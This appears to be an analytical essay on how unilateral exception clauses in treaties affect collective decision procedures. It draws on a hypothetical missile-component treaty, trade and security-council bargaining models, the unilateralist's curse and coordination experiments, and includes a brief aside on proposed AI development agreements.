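# Unilateral exceptions in multilateral agreements and their effect on collective decision procedures

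## What a unilateral exception is and what it can do to a collective procedure

Treaties, alliances and other multilateral agreements usually give their members a collective procedure, which is a rule for deciding things together, such as consensus, majority vote or review by a council or court. Many also contain a unilateral exception, a clause that lets one member depart from an obligation without the others' prior consent on stated grounds such as essential security, self-defence, an emergency or scientific research. An exception can lead a council to decide less than it used to, even if the council keeps all its written powers, because members who can act alone no longer need its permission. It is hard to establish whether exceptions actually have this effect, and how to detect it.

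Suppose five states, Arden, Belmar, Corvia, Dunmore and Estia, are the only producers of a guidance component for missiles. They sign a treaty agreeing that none of them will sell it outside the group unless a council of the five approves the sale by at least four votes. Article 12 adds that nothing in the treaty prevents a member from taking any action it considers necessary for its essential security. In the third year, Arden wants to supply a threatened neighbour. The council votes three to two in favour, one vote short. Arden ships the components anyway and sends the others a letter citing Article 12. On its own reading of the treaty, it has broken no rule. The council still exists, and next month Arden will vote there on a sale by Belmar.

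The four-vote rule is a form of majority voting, under which a decision binds the members who opposed it. Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no member objects. Both rules require prior approval, meaning that the other members judge the sale before it happens. With later review, Arden would ship first, and a council or court would then decide whether Article 12 covered the shipment. If Article 12 itself required prior approval, invoking it would be another council decision rather than a unilateral exception.

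Arden's outside option is what it can get by acting alone when the council refuses. Article 12 improves that option, since without it Arden would have to break the treaty, leave it or give up the sale. The clause can therefore matter even if nobody ever uses it. If Dunmore and Estia know that Arden can ship regardless, they may vote yes in return for a limit on quantities, and the minutes will show the council approving sales by comfortable margins. Bargaining models can be used to calculate how large such concessions should be. States have used threats to leave in a similar way. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes how the United States withdrew, and threatened to withdraw, to press the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to change in the 1970s and 1980s, and later rejoined both.

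How much harm one departure does depends on what the treaty is for. If the five wanted to keep the component away from one hostile army, a single sale that reaches that army defeats the purpose for everyone, which makes theirs a weakest-link agreement. If they only wanted fewer components in circulation, restraint by four of them still achieves something. The same question arises for proposed agreements on artificial intelligence. A compute cap would limit how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model. A pause would halt the development of systems beyond a stated level. Under joint testing, several states or institutes would evaluate models by shared rules. A pause that four states out of five observe could achieve a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what the fifth can build.

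### Neighbouring devices

Arden had other ways to protect its freedom of action. When it joined, it could have entered a reservation, a declaration that some article does not apply to it or applies only in part. The other parties would have known from the start which obligations Arden had not accepted. Some treaties forbid reservations, as Helfer points out in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, and some allow them only to particular clauses.

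An objection procedure lets a member opt out of a collective decision by objecting within a set time. Suppose the council voted to extend the treaty to a newer version of the component, and members had ninety days to object. Arden could object in that time and go on selling the new version without citing essential security or giving any other reason.

A withdrawal clause lets a member leave, usually after a notice period, and most such clauses don't require reasons. Where a treaty has no exit clause but its nature or the parties' intentions allow exit, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires twelve months' notice by default, according to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), and the treaty normally continues for the other members. Unlike a member that withdraws, a state that invokes an exception keeps its seat. This may be the most important difference for the council, because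 Arden sells its own components and still votes on Belmar's.

One member's veto stops the decision for all five, whereas an exception blocks no decision and exempts only the member that uses it. Under consensus, every member in effect holds a veto. A state with both a veto and an exception could block the others' sales while making its own.

Lawyers draw finer distinctions. Viñuales (2016), in *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, listed techniques that include carve-outs, derogations, excuses and exceptions in the strict sense, and argued that the choice of label may affect who bears the burden of proof and how much deference the state receives. Bartels and Paddeu (2020), introducing a collection of essays on the subject, reported two main types. A scope limitation leaves some conduct outside the rule, as when a ban on killing animals does not cover insects. An exception supplies an independent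 reason, such as self-defence, for not applying a rule whose conditions are met. *Permission to Act* (2020), an article on trade and investment law, blurs that line by treating exceptions as permissions that limit what the treaty commands. On that reading, Arden never owed the others any restraint in security matters, and the council strictly had nothing to refuse. On the more usual reading, the duty existed, and Arden would more naturally have to show why it gave way.

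### Six elements of an exception

Two exception clauses can both mention security yet give a party very different amounts of freedom to act alone. That freedom depends on what grounds the clause allows, who judges whether they are met, whether the party must give notice, whether its decision can be reviewed, how long the exception lasts, and what the party must give up in return.

The ground is the condition that must be met before a state may act. The safeguards clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty of 1947, let a member raise barriers when unforeseen developments led imports to cause "serious injury" to its producers. The European Convention on Human Rights allows derogations in war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". An exception for "essential security" sets a looser condition than either of these.

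A clause is self-judging if the party that invokes it assesses, wholly or partly, whether its conditions are met. In *If the State Considers*, Schill and Briese (2009) contrast two clauses from the 1986 convention between France and Djibouti on help in criminal cases. A state may refuse help if the offence is not punishable under both countries' laws, which an outsider can check. It may also refuse if it "considers" that helping would prejudice its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, which leaves the assessment to the refusing state. Schill and Briese distinguish this discretion, which the treaty gives the state, from deference, which a court may choose to show and may later reduce. For example, the European Court of Human Rights defers heavily to governments on emergencies, although the Convention does not oblige it to.

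Self-judging wording is fairly common. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) cites a United Nations database with 148 investment agreements since 2005 that contain self-judging security exceptions, though investment agreements mostly have only two parties. The wording does not necessarily give a state unlimited discretion. Eichberger (2024), in *Self-judgment in international law*, argued that its meaning has changed in stages, which differ in how much exclusive control they leave the state. Courts and trade panels have had to decide the extent of that control.

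Notice rules set whom the state must tell, when, and in what detail. Arden's letter arrived after the shipment, but a letter thirty days earlier would have given Dunmore time to offer something better. Review rules set who examines the act afterwards and with what consequences. Human rights treaties that permit derogations usually combine the two, with notification to the other parties and scrutiny by an international body. Notice has some value even without review, because it makes it possible to count how often the exception is used.

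Duration matters because many of these clauses are designed for a state that will later resume its obligations. Helfer defines an "escape" as a temporary suspension of obligations by a state that remains a party, and the long-standing fear about emergency clauses is that the emergency will never end. For Arden, a time limit would do little, since nobody can recall a component once a foreign army has taken it apart.

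A state that acts alone may have to compensate the others or accept their retaliation. Under the GATT safeguards clause, members that lost trade could suspend "substantially equivalent concessions" if the state raising the barrier offered no compensation. Helfer reports that compensation and retaliation both dwindled to a trivial role, and that members came to rely instead on criteria that the state had to meet and that the others could contest in dispute settlement. Such review can apparently replace compensation and retaliation as a constraint. Article 12 provides for none of these, so the only remaining constraints on Arden are its reputation and its partners' patience.

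Breaking an exception into these parts also shows why "unilateral" is less precise than it looks. All five states agreed to Article 12, and if it required advance notice, a hearing and compensation, Arden would invoke it alone but through a procedure that involved the other states. Helfer's table of flexibility devices lists escape clauses and self-judging exclusions as unilateral, and plain "exceptions and limitations" as collective. *IL/IR Symposium*, Swaine's comment on Helfer's chapter, calls the distinction "inherently unsatisfying", because states do not always use the unilateral devices autonomously and particular states may capture the collective ones.

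That seems right to a point. A government may clear an exception with its allies in advance, and a council may vote as its largest member wishes. But we can still ask whether the others had the power to stop a given act beforehand, and in the case of Arden's shipment they did not.

### Three signs of practical weight

The practical weight of a collective procedure is how far its outcome changes what the parties do. The written text is a poor guide to this because states sometimes ignore the authority that an agreement formally confers, or redefine it through unwritten practice. The text can also make a procedure look weaker than it is. Helfer observes that concern for reputation, unequal power or settled habit may keep states from invoking a flexibility clause, so that it exists only in principle. The evidence therefore has to come from the parties' conduct, and there are three things to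 look for.

One measure is the share of relevant conduct that passes through the procedure. Suppose the five make twenty outside sales in the treaty's first five years and bring eighteen to the council, then make twenty more in the next five years and bring six. The share has fallen from 90 to 30 per cent. Counting invocations of Article 12 would show this fall only if members invoked the article openly, and they might not. GATT members often persuaded one another to restrain exports "voluntarily", and these grey-area measures were often more pervasive than formal use of the safeguards clause. The count therefore has to include all sales, even those that nobody reported under any article. It should also give more important sales more weight, since a council may still vote on every trivial sale but no longer on the important ones.

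Another sign is whether the council's decisions change what the excepted party does, which is easiest to see when the two disagree. If the council refuses four of Arden's sales and Arden drops three of them, even though it could have used Article 12 each time, the refusals are influencing Arden. Forty approvals followed by forty sales would show very little, because everyone may have agreed, or the council may have learned to approve sales it could not prevent.

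A unilateral exception can also change how other states behave. Helfer notes that states have less reason to invest in complying when they expect their partners to use a flexibility clause to shirk. Dunmore, which voted against Arden's sale and watched it go ahead, may invoke its own essential security interests to justify a sale. This could happen quickly in a weakest-link agreement, because Dunmore's restraint achieves nothing once the hostile army has the component. Continued compliance is easy to misread, however, since Dunmore may simply have no customers.

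These signs need not move together. A council might lose all influence over Arden and still govern the other four for years.

### Three rival hypotheses

The pessimistic hypothesis is that exceptions make collective procedures ineffective. Schill and Briese warn that a self-judging clause may tempt a state to use its discretion more broadly than the parties anticipated when they signed, and so destroy the cooperation the clause was meant to make possible. If this is right, all three signs should worsen, relative to similar procedures without exceptions, as exceptions become broader, easier to invoke or more frequently used.

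Another view treats exceptions as insurance. A government that cannot foresee its future needs will accept a deeper commitment if it has a way out of the worst case, and more governments will join. Arden might never have signed without Article 12, in which case there would be no council for it to bypass. The relevant comparison is therefore with what the five states would have had without the clause, which may be a weaker treaty or none. Hollowing out and insurance can both occur under the same treaty, since a clause may persuade five states to sign and then weaken their council ten years later.

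Exceptions may merely formalise power that states would have used anyway. Helfer found that under enough pressure some states quit international organisations even when the rules gave them no way out. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. Swaine suspects that governments design flexibility clauses largely according to whether they or their partners will need them, which would make a broad exception a sign of bargaining strength. But the states that withdrew returned within a few years, accepted the organisations' description of their departure as a temporary lapse in participation, and often paid part of the dues they had missed. This is hard to explain if the rules had no influence on them.

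The cleanest test would change the clause and hold power constant. If the five deleted Article 12, the article would prove to have mattered only if Arden then shipped less, rather than shipping just as much under another label. Such comparisons are rare. States tend to write exceptions where they expect trouble, so when a treaty has a broad exception and a weak council, the subject matter may explain the weakness. Treaties that failed for lack of an exception are also mostly missing from the collections that researchers count.

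## Formal models of exceptions, bargaining and votes

In a formal model, an author can remove Article 12, hold the power of the five states constant and work out what changes. But the answer depends on the author's assumptions, above all about why a state acts alone. The state may be giving way to domestic pressure, pursuing an interest the others don't share, or making an honest mistake about what is good for everyone.

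### The price of an escape

The most developed argument for exceptions comes from research on trade. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two identical countries that trade one good and reset their import barriers every period. Each government cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and the profits of its own firm. The weight it puts on those profits changes at random, for example because of an import surge or a new technology that eliminates jobs. Each government knows how strong the pressure for protection is at home in the current period, but not how strong it is abroad or how strong it will be in later periods.

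Within a single year the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by raising its barrier while the other keeps its own low, yet both do better with low barriers than with high ones. Only the future holds the agreement together, because if one government cheats, the other retaliates for ever. Write B for what a government gains by cheating this year, P and N for its average yearly payoff when both cooperate and when both protect, and δ for the value it puts on next year relative to this one. The government keeps its word if

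B < δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N),

and the agreement is safe only if this holds for the largest B that can ever occur. One sufficiently bad year at home ends cooperation for good.

An escape clause also lets the government raise its barrier for the year, pay a cost k, and return to the agreement afterwards without retaliation. Let K be the highest cost it would pay rather than leave for good. If k is no higher than K, the government complies when B is below k and escapes when B reaches k. If k exceeds K, the government never uses the clause. It complies unless B exceeds K, in which case it leaves for good, as it would have done without the clause.

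A hypothetical example shows why k should be neither zero nor prohibitive. Suppose a government would gain 1 by raising its barrier in nine years out of ten, and 8 in the tenth, when pressure peaks. Its partner loses 5 each time the barrier is raised. The future of the agreement is worth 6 to each government, so K is 6.

With k at 0.5, both governments use the clause every year, and the agreement achieves nothing. With k at 2, a government uses it only in a bad year, when it gains 8 and loses 2 while its partner loses 5, which leaves the pair slightly ahead. With k at 7, neither government uses the clause, and one that has a bad year leaves the agreement for good because 8 exceeds 6. If bad years strike the two governments independently, at least one has a bad year in 19 per cent of years, so the agreement lasts about five years on average.

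Rosendorff and Milner prove more generally that any cost up to K sustains the agreement, and that a higher cost within that range makes escapes rarer. But a higher cost is also a larger loss whenever a government pays it, because in their model nobody receives the money. Two identical governments bargaining in advance therefore choose a moderate cost, never one above K. In the example, they would choose a cost just over 1.

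The penalty needs no outside enforcer, because a government that doesn't pay it faces permanent retaliation. The institution only has to check the payment and tell the other side. No one has to judge whether the pressure was real, since a government that pays 2 to escape has shown that escaping was worth at least 2 to it. This matters for self-judging clauses, where a penalty can partly replace a judge. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, studied agreements in which governments know their own political pressures privately and no court enforces the bargain. Article 12 has neither a judge nor a penalty, so the model implies that Arden will invoke the clause whenever it is even mildly convenient, unless its partners' irritation harms Arden substantially.

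GATT's record partly fits this. Members invoked the safeguards clause, which entitled exporters to compensation or retaliation, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping duties, a less burdensome way to protect an industry, more than two thousand times after 1970. In the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization, negotiators made the safeguards clause easier to use by suspending compensation and retaliation for the first three years of use. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa explained the pattern in the United States differently, arguing that firms file antidumping complaints because they are more likely to win them. Rosendorff and Milner answer that firms lose safeguards cases because that relief burdens the government more. Both explanations could be true, and the number of times each measure was used isn't enough to distinguish between them.

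The result depends on the two countries being identical. A government that can absorb shocks would want a high k, while a government that lobbies easily capture would want a low k, and Rosendorff and Milner leave bargaining between such governments for later work. They also treat political pressure as exogenous. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* challenges this assumption and applies its argument to the escape clause, among other cases. The objection is reasonable because an industry that knows an escape exists has a reason to lobby for it, so the clause might produce some of the bad years it was meant to accommodate.

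### From two parties to five

Suppose each of the five component producers invokes its exception in 10 per cent of years, independently of the others. The chance that none does so in a given year is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so at least one invokes its exception in 41 per cent of years. With twenty parties, the figure would be 88 per cent.

A trade agreement can survive escapes at this rate because the damage is roughly proportional to their number. In an average year, nine tenths of the commitments hold. Where one does not, exporters temporarily lose one market, the importer may compensate them, and it later removes the barrier. In a weakest-link agreement, where a single escape defeats the common purpose, the same conduct does so in 41 per cent of years.

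The problem is worse if the harm is permanent, as when a hostile army obtains the component, because then no party can invoke the exception in any year. The chance that five parties get through ten years without an invocation is 0.9⁵⁰, about half of one per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of ten years without one, each party could invoke the exception only about once in 475 years. No plausible penalty would make invocations of a usable exception that rare, and a penalty does not help the other parties once the component has gone.

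If one crisis drove all five states to invoke the exception together, a weakest-link agreement would fail in only 10 per cent of years, instead of 41 per cent with independent shocks, but a trade agreement would lose all its markets at once. Rosendorff and Milner assumed independent shocks to keep the mathematics manageable and expected correlated shocks to leave their central result intact, which seems right for trade.

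Rosendorff and Milner report that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces contain no temporary escape, although some allow withdrawal after notice. They suggest that leaders face fewer unexpected domestic pressures over arms control than over trade. Another possible explanation, based on the arithmetic, is that a temporary exception would give the other side very little, because a missile built during a year's escape still exists the year after. Both explanations fit the treaties. A pause in AI development, which Gan has modelled formally, may have the same difficulty if nobody can undo what a developer learned during an exemption.

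### Unanimous votes and unused exceptions

An exception can also matter when nobody uses it. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modelled bargaining between a superpower and other states that have vetoes and conflicting interests. The superpower can also act outside the Council, alone or with an ally. Voeten found that this ability helps it reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though usually not on the terms it likes best.

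A much simpler case shows the mechanism. The possible decisions lie on a line from 0 to 1. The status quo is 0, and the other states prefer it. State A wants 1 and can bring it about alone, but with a penalty of 0.3, which might be money, lost goodwill or legal trouble. Each state's loss is the distance between the outcome and what it wanted.

Acting alone is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to A, so A will accept any joint decision of 0.7 or more. The others prefer 0.7 to 1, so they vote for 0.7 unanimously, and A never invokes its exception. If A lost 0.8 by acting alone, the others would need to offer only 0.2. If A lost more than 1, its threat to act alone would not be credible, and the others would stay at 0.

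Suppose that A would lose 0.8 by breaking the treaty, but an exception lets it act alone and lose only 0.3. Adding the exception moves the outcome from 0.2 to 0.7. A researcher would find no invocations and only unanimous votes both before and after the change. To detect the effect, the researcher would have to compare the content of the decisions and know independently what A wanted.

In the same example, the council moves A from 1, the position it would choose alone, to 0.7. No voting rule could move A further, because the difference of 0.3 equals the loss A would incur by acting alone. A penalty for using an exception, Rosendorff and Milner's k, therefore makes invocations rarer and also gives the other states a better bargain when nobody invokes the exception.

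An outside option can also lead a council to make more decisions, even as it reduces the council's hold over one member. If A had been unable to act alone, the others would have stayed at 0 and the council would have decided nothing. Voeten set out to explain why cooperation through the Security Council increased greatly after the Cold War. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied his argument to Syria, where the United States and Russia had just agreed on a plan to remove the government's chemical weapons and were about to put it to the Council.

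The worked case depends on two assumptions. The first is that the others make the offer. If A could make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal instead, it could demand almost 1, because the others expect to lose 1 if they refuse. The second is that everybody knows A's cost. Suppose the others think that 0.3 and 0.8 are equally likely. If they offer 0.7, A accepts in either case and they lose 0.7. If they offer 0.2, they lose 0.2 when A's cost is high, but 1 when it is low and A acts alone, for an average of 0.6. They therefore offer 0.2, and half the time A acts alone, although a joint decision at 0.75 would have been better for both A and the others.

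Voeten reports the same kind of result, in which uncertainty about whether the superpower would act leads to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid. If that is right, the number of invocations partly reflects how badly states misjudge one another. A year with many invocations might be one in which states were confused about A's resolve, and A could have just as much influence over the council in a year with few.

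Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* offers another explanation of why powerful states use councils. Going through a neutral body with a varied membership, it argues, informs foreign leaders and publics about the coercing state's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy, and this information determines how much support they give. On this view, part of A's 0.3 is the suspicion that follows when it acts without approval, so the figure depends on the council's reputation. If the council approved everything A planned to do, its approval would no longer reassure anyone, and A would presumably lose less by acting without it. This is speculative, but it suggests that concessions to one member could weaken a council over time even if its rules stayed the same.

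Weaker members might also want an exception. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models bargaining in a committee and applies the model to the Security Council. In every equilibrium of the model, members without a veto gain nothing from the committee's decisions. An exception would give such a member something to bargain with, if it had the means to act.

### Honest mistakes and the unilateralist's curse

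States may also disagree when they all want the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members care only about the common good, each of whom can carry out some initiative alone. One example is a country that cools the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere after nineteen equally capable countries have decided against it. Each member estimates the initiative's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The initiative therefore goes ahead if the most optimistic member's estimate is positive, and the larger the group, the further that estimate tends to lie above the true value. Buyers at auctions face a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

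If p is the chance that one member wrongly judges a harmful act to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, provided they err independently. Suppose their errors are also normally distributed and the act's true value is one standard deviation below zero. One member then acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. At least one of five does so 58 per cent of the time, whereas a majority of the five would approve the act only 3 per cent of the time.

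The same calculation for a beneficial act, with a true value one standard deviation above zero, shows what each rule gives up.

| Who must favour the act | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | about 0.01% | 42% |

The bottom row shows the reverse of the curse. When every member has a veto, a single pessimist can block a proposal, and the five members block a good one 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as formally equivalent. They mention vetoes in the Security Council, but note that some presumably reflect national interests, while others may reflect different estimates of the common good.

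For acts that a single state can carry out, a fully self-judging exception moves a council from its current row to the top one. The change is greatest for a council that works by consensus. Without the exception, such a council lets through almost no harmful acts and fewer than half of the good ones, but with it, most harmful acts and nearly all good ones go through. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of act is more common and how bad the harmful ones are.

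The paper offers several ways to counter the curse. Members can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may be slow, may be dangerous when the information is sensitive, and doesn't always produce agreement. They can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. A member that favours the act should estimate its value on the assumption that all the other members are less optimistic.

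If good and bad initiatives are equally common, four members do best when each acts only if it estimates the initiative's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. In the example, this cuts the chance that the harmful act goes ahead from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while the beneficial act still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. A treaty could build in such a margin by requiring that action be clearly necessary, instead of only requiring a member to believe that it is necessary.

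Under the remaining remedy, members keep their own beliefs but defer when they act. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, where they cannot communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, because the most optimistic member would no longer decide automatically. American microbiologists deferred to a group decision in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines. According to the paper, deference is less promising among states. Where no international rule exists, deferring to national law leaves the decision to whichever nation judges the initiative most favourably.

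Bostrom and colleagues also describe a case very close to Arden's. Five nations can each carry out a geoengineering project, and four agree to accept the result of a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see an argument for excluding it, because it would influence the others' choices without giving up any of its own, and because exclusion would encourage states to defer. They don't settle the question. In a treaty like the one with Article 12, every member could use the exception to act as the fifth nation does, so excluding all who have that option would leave no one to vote. A narrower rule, suspending a member's vote on the sales of others for as long as it relies on the exception, would address the fairness complaint more directly.

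Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often manage the curse. A single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because long negotiations between governments would pool their estimates first. He expects trouble mainly with small chances of disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. This is much less reassuring about treaty exceptions than about treaties in general, because an exception without prior notice lets a state skip the negotiation that would have corrected its mistake.

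A more basic objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed doing so. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so conformist that some excess of unilateral action did good. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), added that conformity may strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. The five component producers could be such a group if what they called export control were mainly a way to keep prices high.

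The numerical result depends on the five members' errors being independent. If all five relied on the same faulty intelligence report, they would be wrong together, and every row of the table would show 16 per cent for the harmful act and 84 per cent for the beneficial one, so voting would add nothing. Allies who share intelligence probably fall somewhere between full independence and identical errors. The assumption of a common good is even more doubtful for security exceptions, because Arden may judge the sale accurately but care more about its neighbour than Belmar does. In that case sharing information won't help, and the problem is again bargaining.

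### Informal control and deeper commitments

A powerful state may not need a written exception. Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that states with attractive outside options cannot commit themselves to rules that hurt them when they care intensely about the outcome, so international organisations give their strongest members informal ways to get what they want. Stone describes formal voting and power-based influence as two ways of deciding that coexist in the same organisation. The formal rules apply in ordinary times, and the leading state takes control when the stakes are high. Stone uses this to explain how the United States can control the International Monetary Fund with only 17 per cent of the votes.

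The other members can defend themselves by leaving, because their participation is voluntary. Stone defines legitimacy in terms of this voluntary participation and argues that a leading state that abuses its informal privileges makes the organisation less useful. Suppose membership brings Belmar a benefit of 1 in an ordinary year and a loss of 6 in a year when Arden overrides the council. Belmar breaks even if Arden overrides the council one year in seven. If Arden does so more often, Belmar does better outside, and Arden loses the organisation it was controlling.

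On this account, Article 12 gives Arden little except a respectable explanation, because Arden could already override the council before the clause existed. Estia, which had no informal influence, gains a new freedom on paper and perhaps in practice. Stone's argument implies that if the five later deleted the clause, Estia's conduct would change more than Arden's. If Arden's conduct changed just as much, the clause must have done more than formalise its power. A written exception with a duty of notice may even improve matters if it replaces private phone calls with letters that every member can read.

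The account holds only if high stakes are occasional. The IMF does much routine business, on which a leading state can accept losing. A council that votes a few times a year on missile components may have no routine business, in which case informal control would cover everything it does.

If strong states won't be bound in a crisis anyway, it is useful to ask what the others can get in return for admitting it. Rosendorff and Milner claim that exceptions make cooperation deeper and agreements easier to reach, but they prove something somewhat narrower. With a suitable penalty for using an escape clause, states can sustain cooperation however little they value the future, whereas without the clause only patient states can. They add that a government that can escape later has less reason to bargain hard over the initial terms. James Fearon had argued that states bargain harder when they expect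 an agreement to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer, and an escape clause reduces this effect.

The argument that escape clauses lead to deeper agreements rests more on observation than on formal models. Alan Sykes argued that trade negotiators concede more when they know they can escape their concessions, and many analysts believe that numerous countries would not have signed GATT without its safeguards.

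The strength of this reply depends on the type of agreement. Suppose five states would accept a strict treaty, worth 100 a year when everyone complies, only if it contained an exception that each would use in 10 per cent of years. Without an exception, they would accept only a weaker treaty, worth 70 a year, and would always observe it. If benefits rise in proportion to compliance, the strict treaty yields an average of 90 a year, so the states do better with it than with the weaker treaty. In a weakest-link agreement, the strict treaty yields its 100 only when all five comply, which happens in 59 per cent of years. Its average yield is then 59, and the states would do better with the weaker treaty.

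## Laboratory and survey experiments

In experiments, unlike in models, real people decide how to react when someone else departs from an agreement. No published experiment appears to have let players invoke an exception clause. Existing experiments test mechanisms that a clause's effect depends on, such as whether people keep cooperating when one of them might not. Most players are students playing for a few dollars or euros.

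### Large groups and pairs

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes a game, played by 107 students, that closely resembles the weakest-link agreement. In groups of 14 to 16, each player privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Everyone's pay rose with the lowest number chosen in the group, and players who chose a higher number earned less than those who chose the lowest. Each player earned $1.30 for the round if all chose 7, and 70 cents if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

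No player gained when the lowest number chosen in the group was low. The players were uncertain only about one another's choices, as Crawford (1997) describes the design in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. Yet within ten rounds the lowest number had fallen to 1 in all seven large groups, whereas most pairs who kept the same partner settled on 7. Crawford (1991) argued in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that the usual refinements of equilibrium theory don't explain this pattern, and that players were adapting to their uncertainty about the others.

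The payoffs explain why group size matters so much. If the only choices were 1 and 7, choosing 7 would pay better whenever the chance that everyone else chose 7 exceeded one half. With a single partner, that person need only be slightly more likely than not to choose 7. With 14 others who decide independently, each must be about 95 per cent likely to do so. If each member used an exception 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all 14 others chose 7 would be only 23 per cent, so a cautious member would choose 1 before anyone had invoked the exception. In a group of five, the requirement drops to 84 per cent, and the same exception would be tolerable. An agreement among the five component producers might therefore survive a clause that would ruin a treaty among fifteen members.

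This is an inference from the payoffs, since the experiment contained no exceptions. The players also could not talk to each other, a restriction that fits diplomacy poorly. Experimental economists disagree about how common such failures are.

### Known and unknown danger points

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a danger point, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players could communicate by proposing a group target and pledging individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

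Groups avoided the loss 18 times out of 20 when they knew the danger point was 150 chips, but all 20 groups suffered it when the danger point could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Players facing an uncertain danger point proposed higher targets than the others, about 167 chips on average, but then bought fewer than 80.

We can see why by working out what one more chip is worth. Suppose the danger point is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips between them. If the tenth player buys nothing, he saves €5.25 but loses €15. Now suppose the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. An extra chip then lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and pays him another 5 cents. The chip costs €1, so he loses money by buying it, although it is worth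 €2 to the group as a whole. If the range were only ten chips wide, the same chip would be worth €1.55 to him. He would break even if the range were just under 16 chips wide.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with five ranges, using ten groups of ten players for each.

| Danger point, in chips | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
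|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups. If so, the later paper adds three new tests instead of five. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that other researchers have since found the same contrast between known and unknown danger points, and that even an uncertain danger point produces more cooperation than having no danger point.

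When everyone knows the danger point, a member that departs from the agreement brings the loss on itself, so even a loosely worded exception might stay unused. Cooperation collapsed in these games when the danger point was vague, even though no exception was available. A researcher studying a failed treaty with a vague danger point and a broad security clause could therefore easily blame the clause for a failure that would have happened anyway.

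In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the danger point, a single player bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged, and the others found out only when it was too late. If that player had announced in advance that he or she would buy none, the other nine could have replaced the 15 missing chips for about €1.70 per player, and each would have saved €15. A group could even have covered two such absences, but not three, because seven players can buy only 140 chips. So advance notice may help a great deal when the other parties can make up the shortfall. It would help much less in the component treaty, where Belmar cannot cancel out Arden's sale by selling less itself. A free right to announce an exemption would presumably also lead more parties to announce one, but nobody has tested how many.

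Reviewing pledges later may help less than it seems to. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes another game by Barrett and Dannenberg, which tested whether periodic review, as in the Paris Agreement, would lead players to reach their common goal. As the headline suggests, the outlet took the results as a bad sign for the agreement.

### Departures that might be accidents

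In these threshold games, the decision that counted came only once, but most treaties last for years, and a state that sees a partner invoke an exception has to decide whether the emergency was real or a pretext. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied a similar problem with 384 people at a Harvard laboratory. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 7 in 8 chance of another round after each one. In some versions, the computer reversed a player's move at a known rate. The partner saw the resulting move but could not tell whether the player had meant it.

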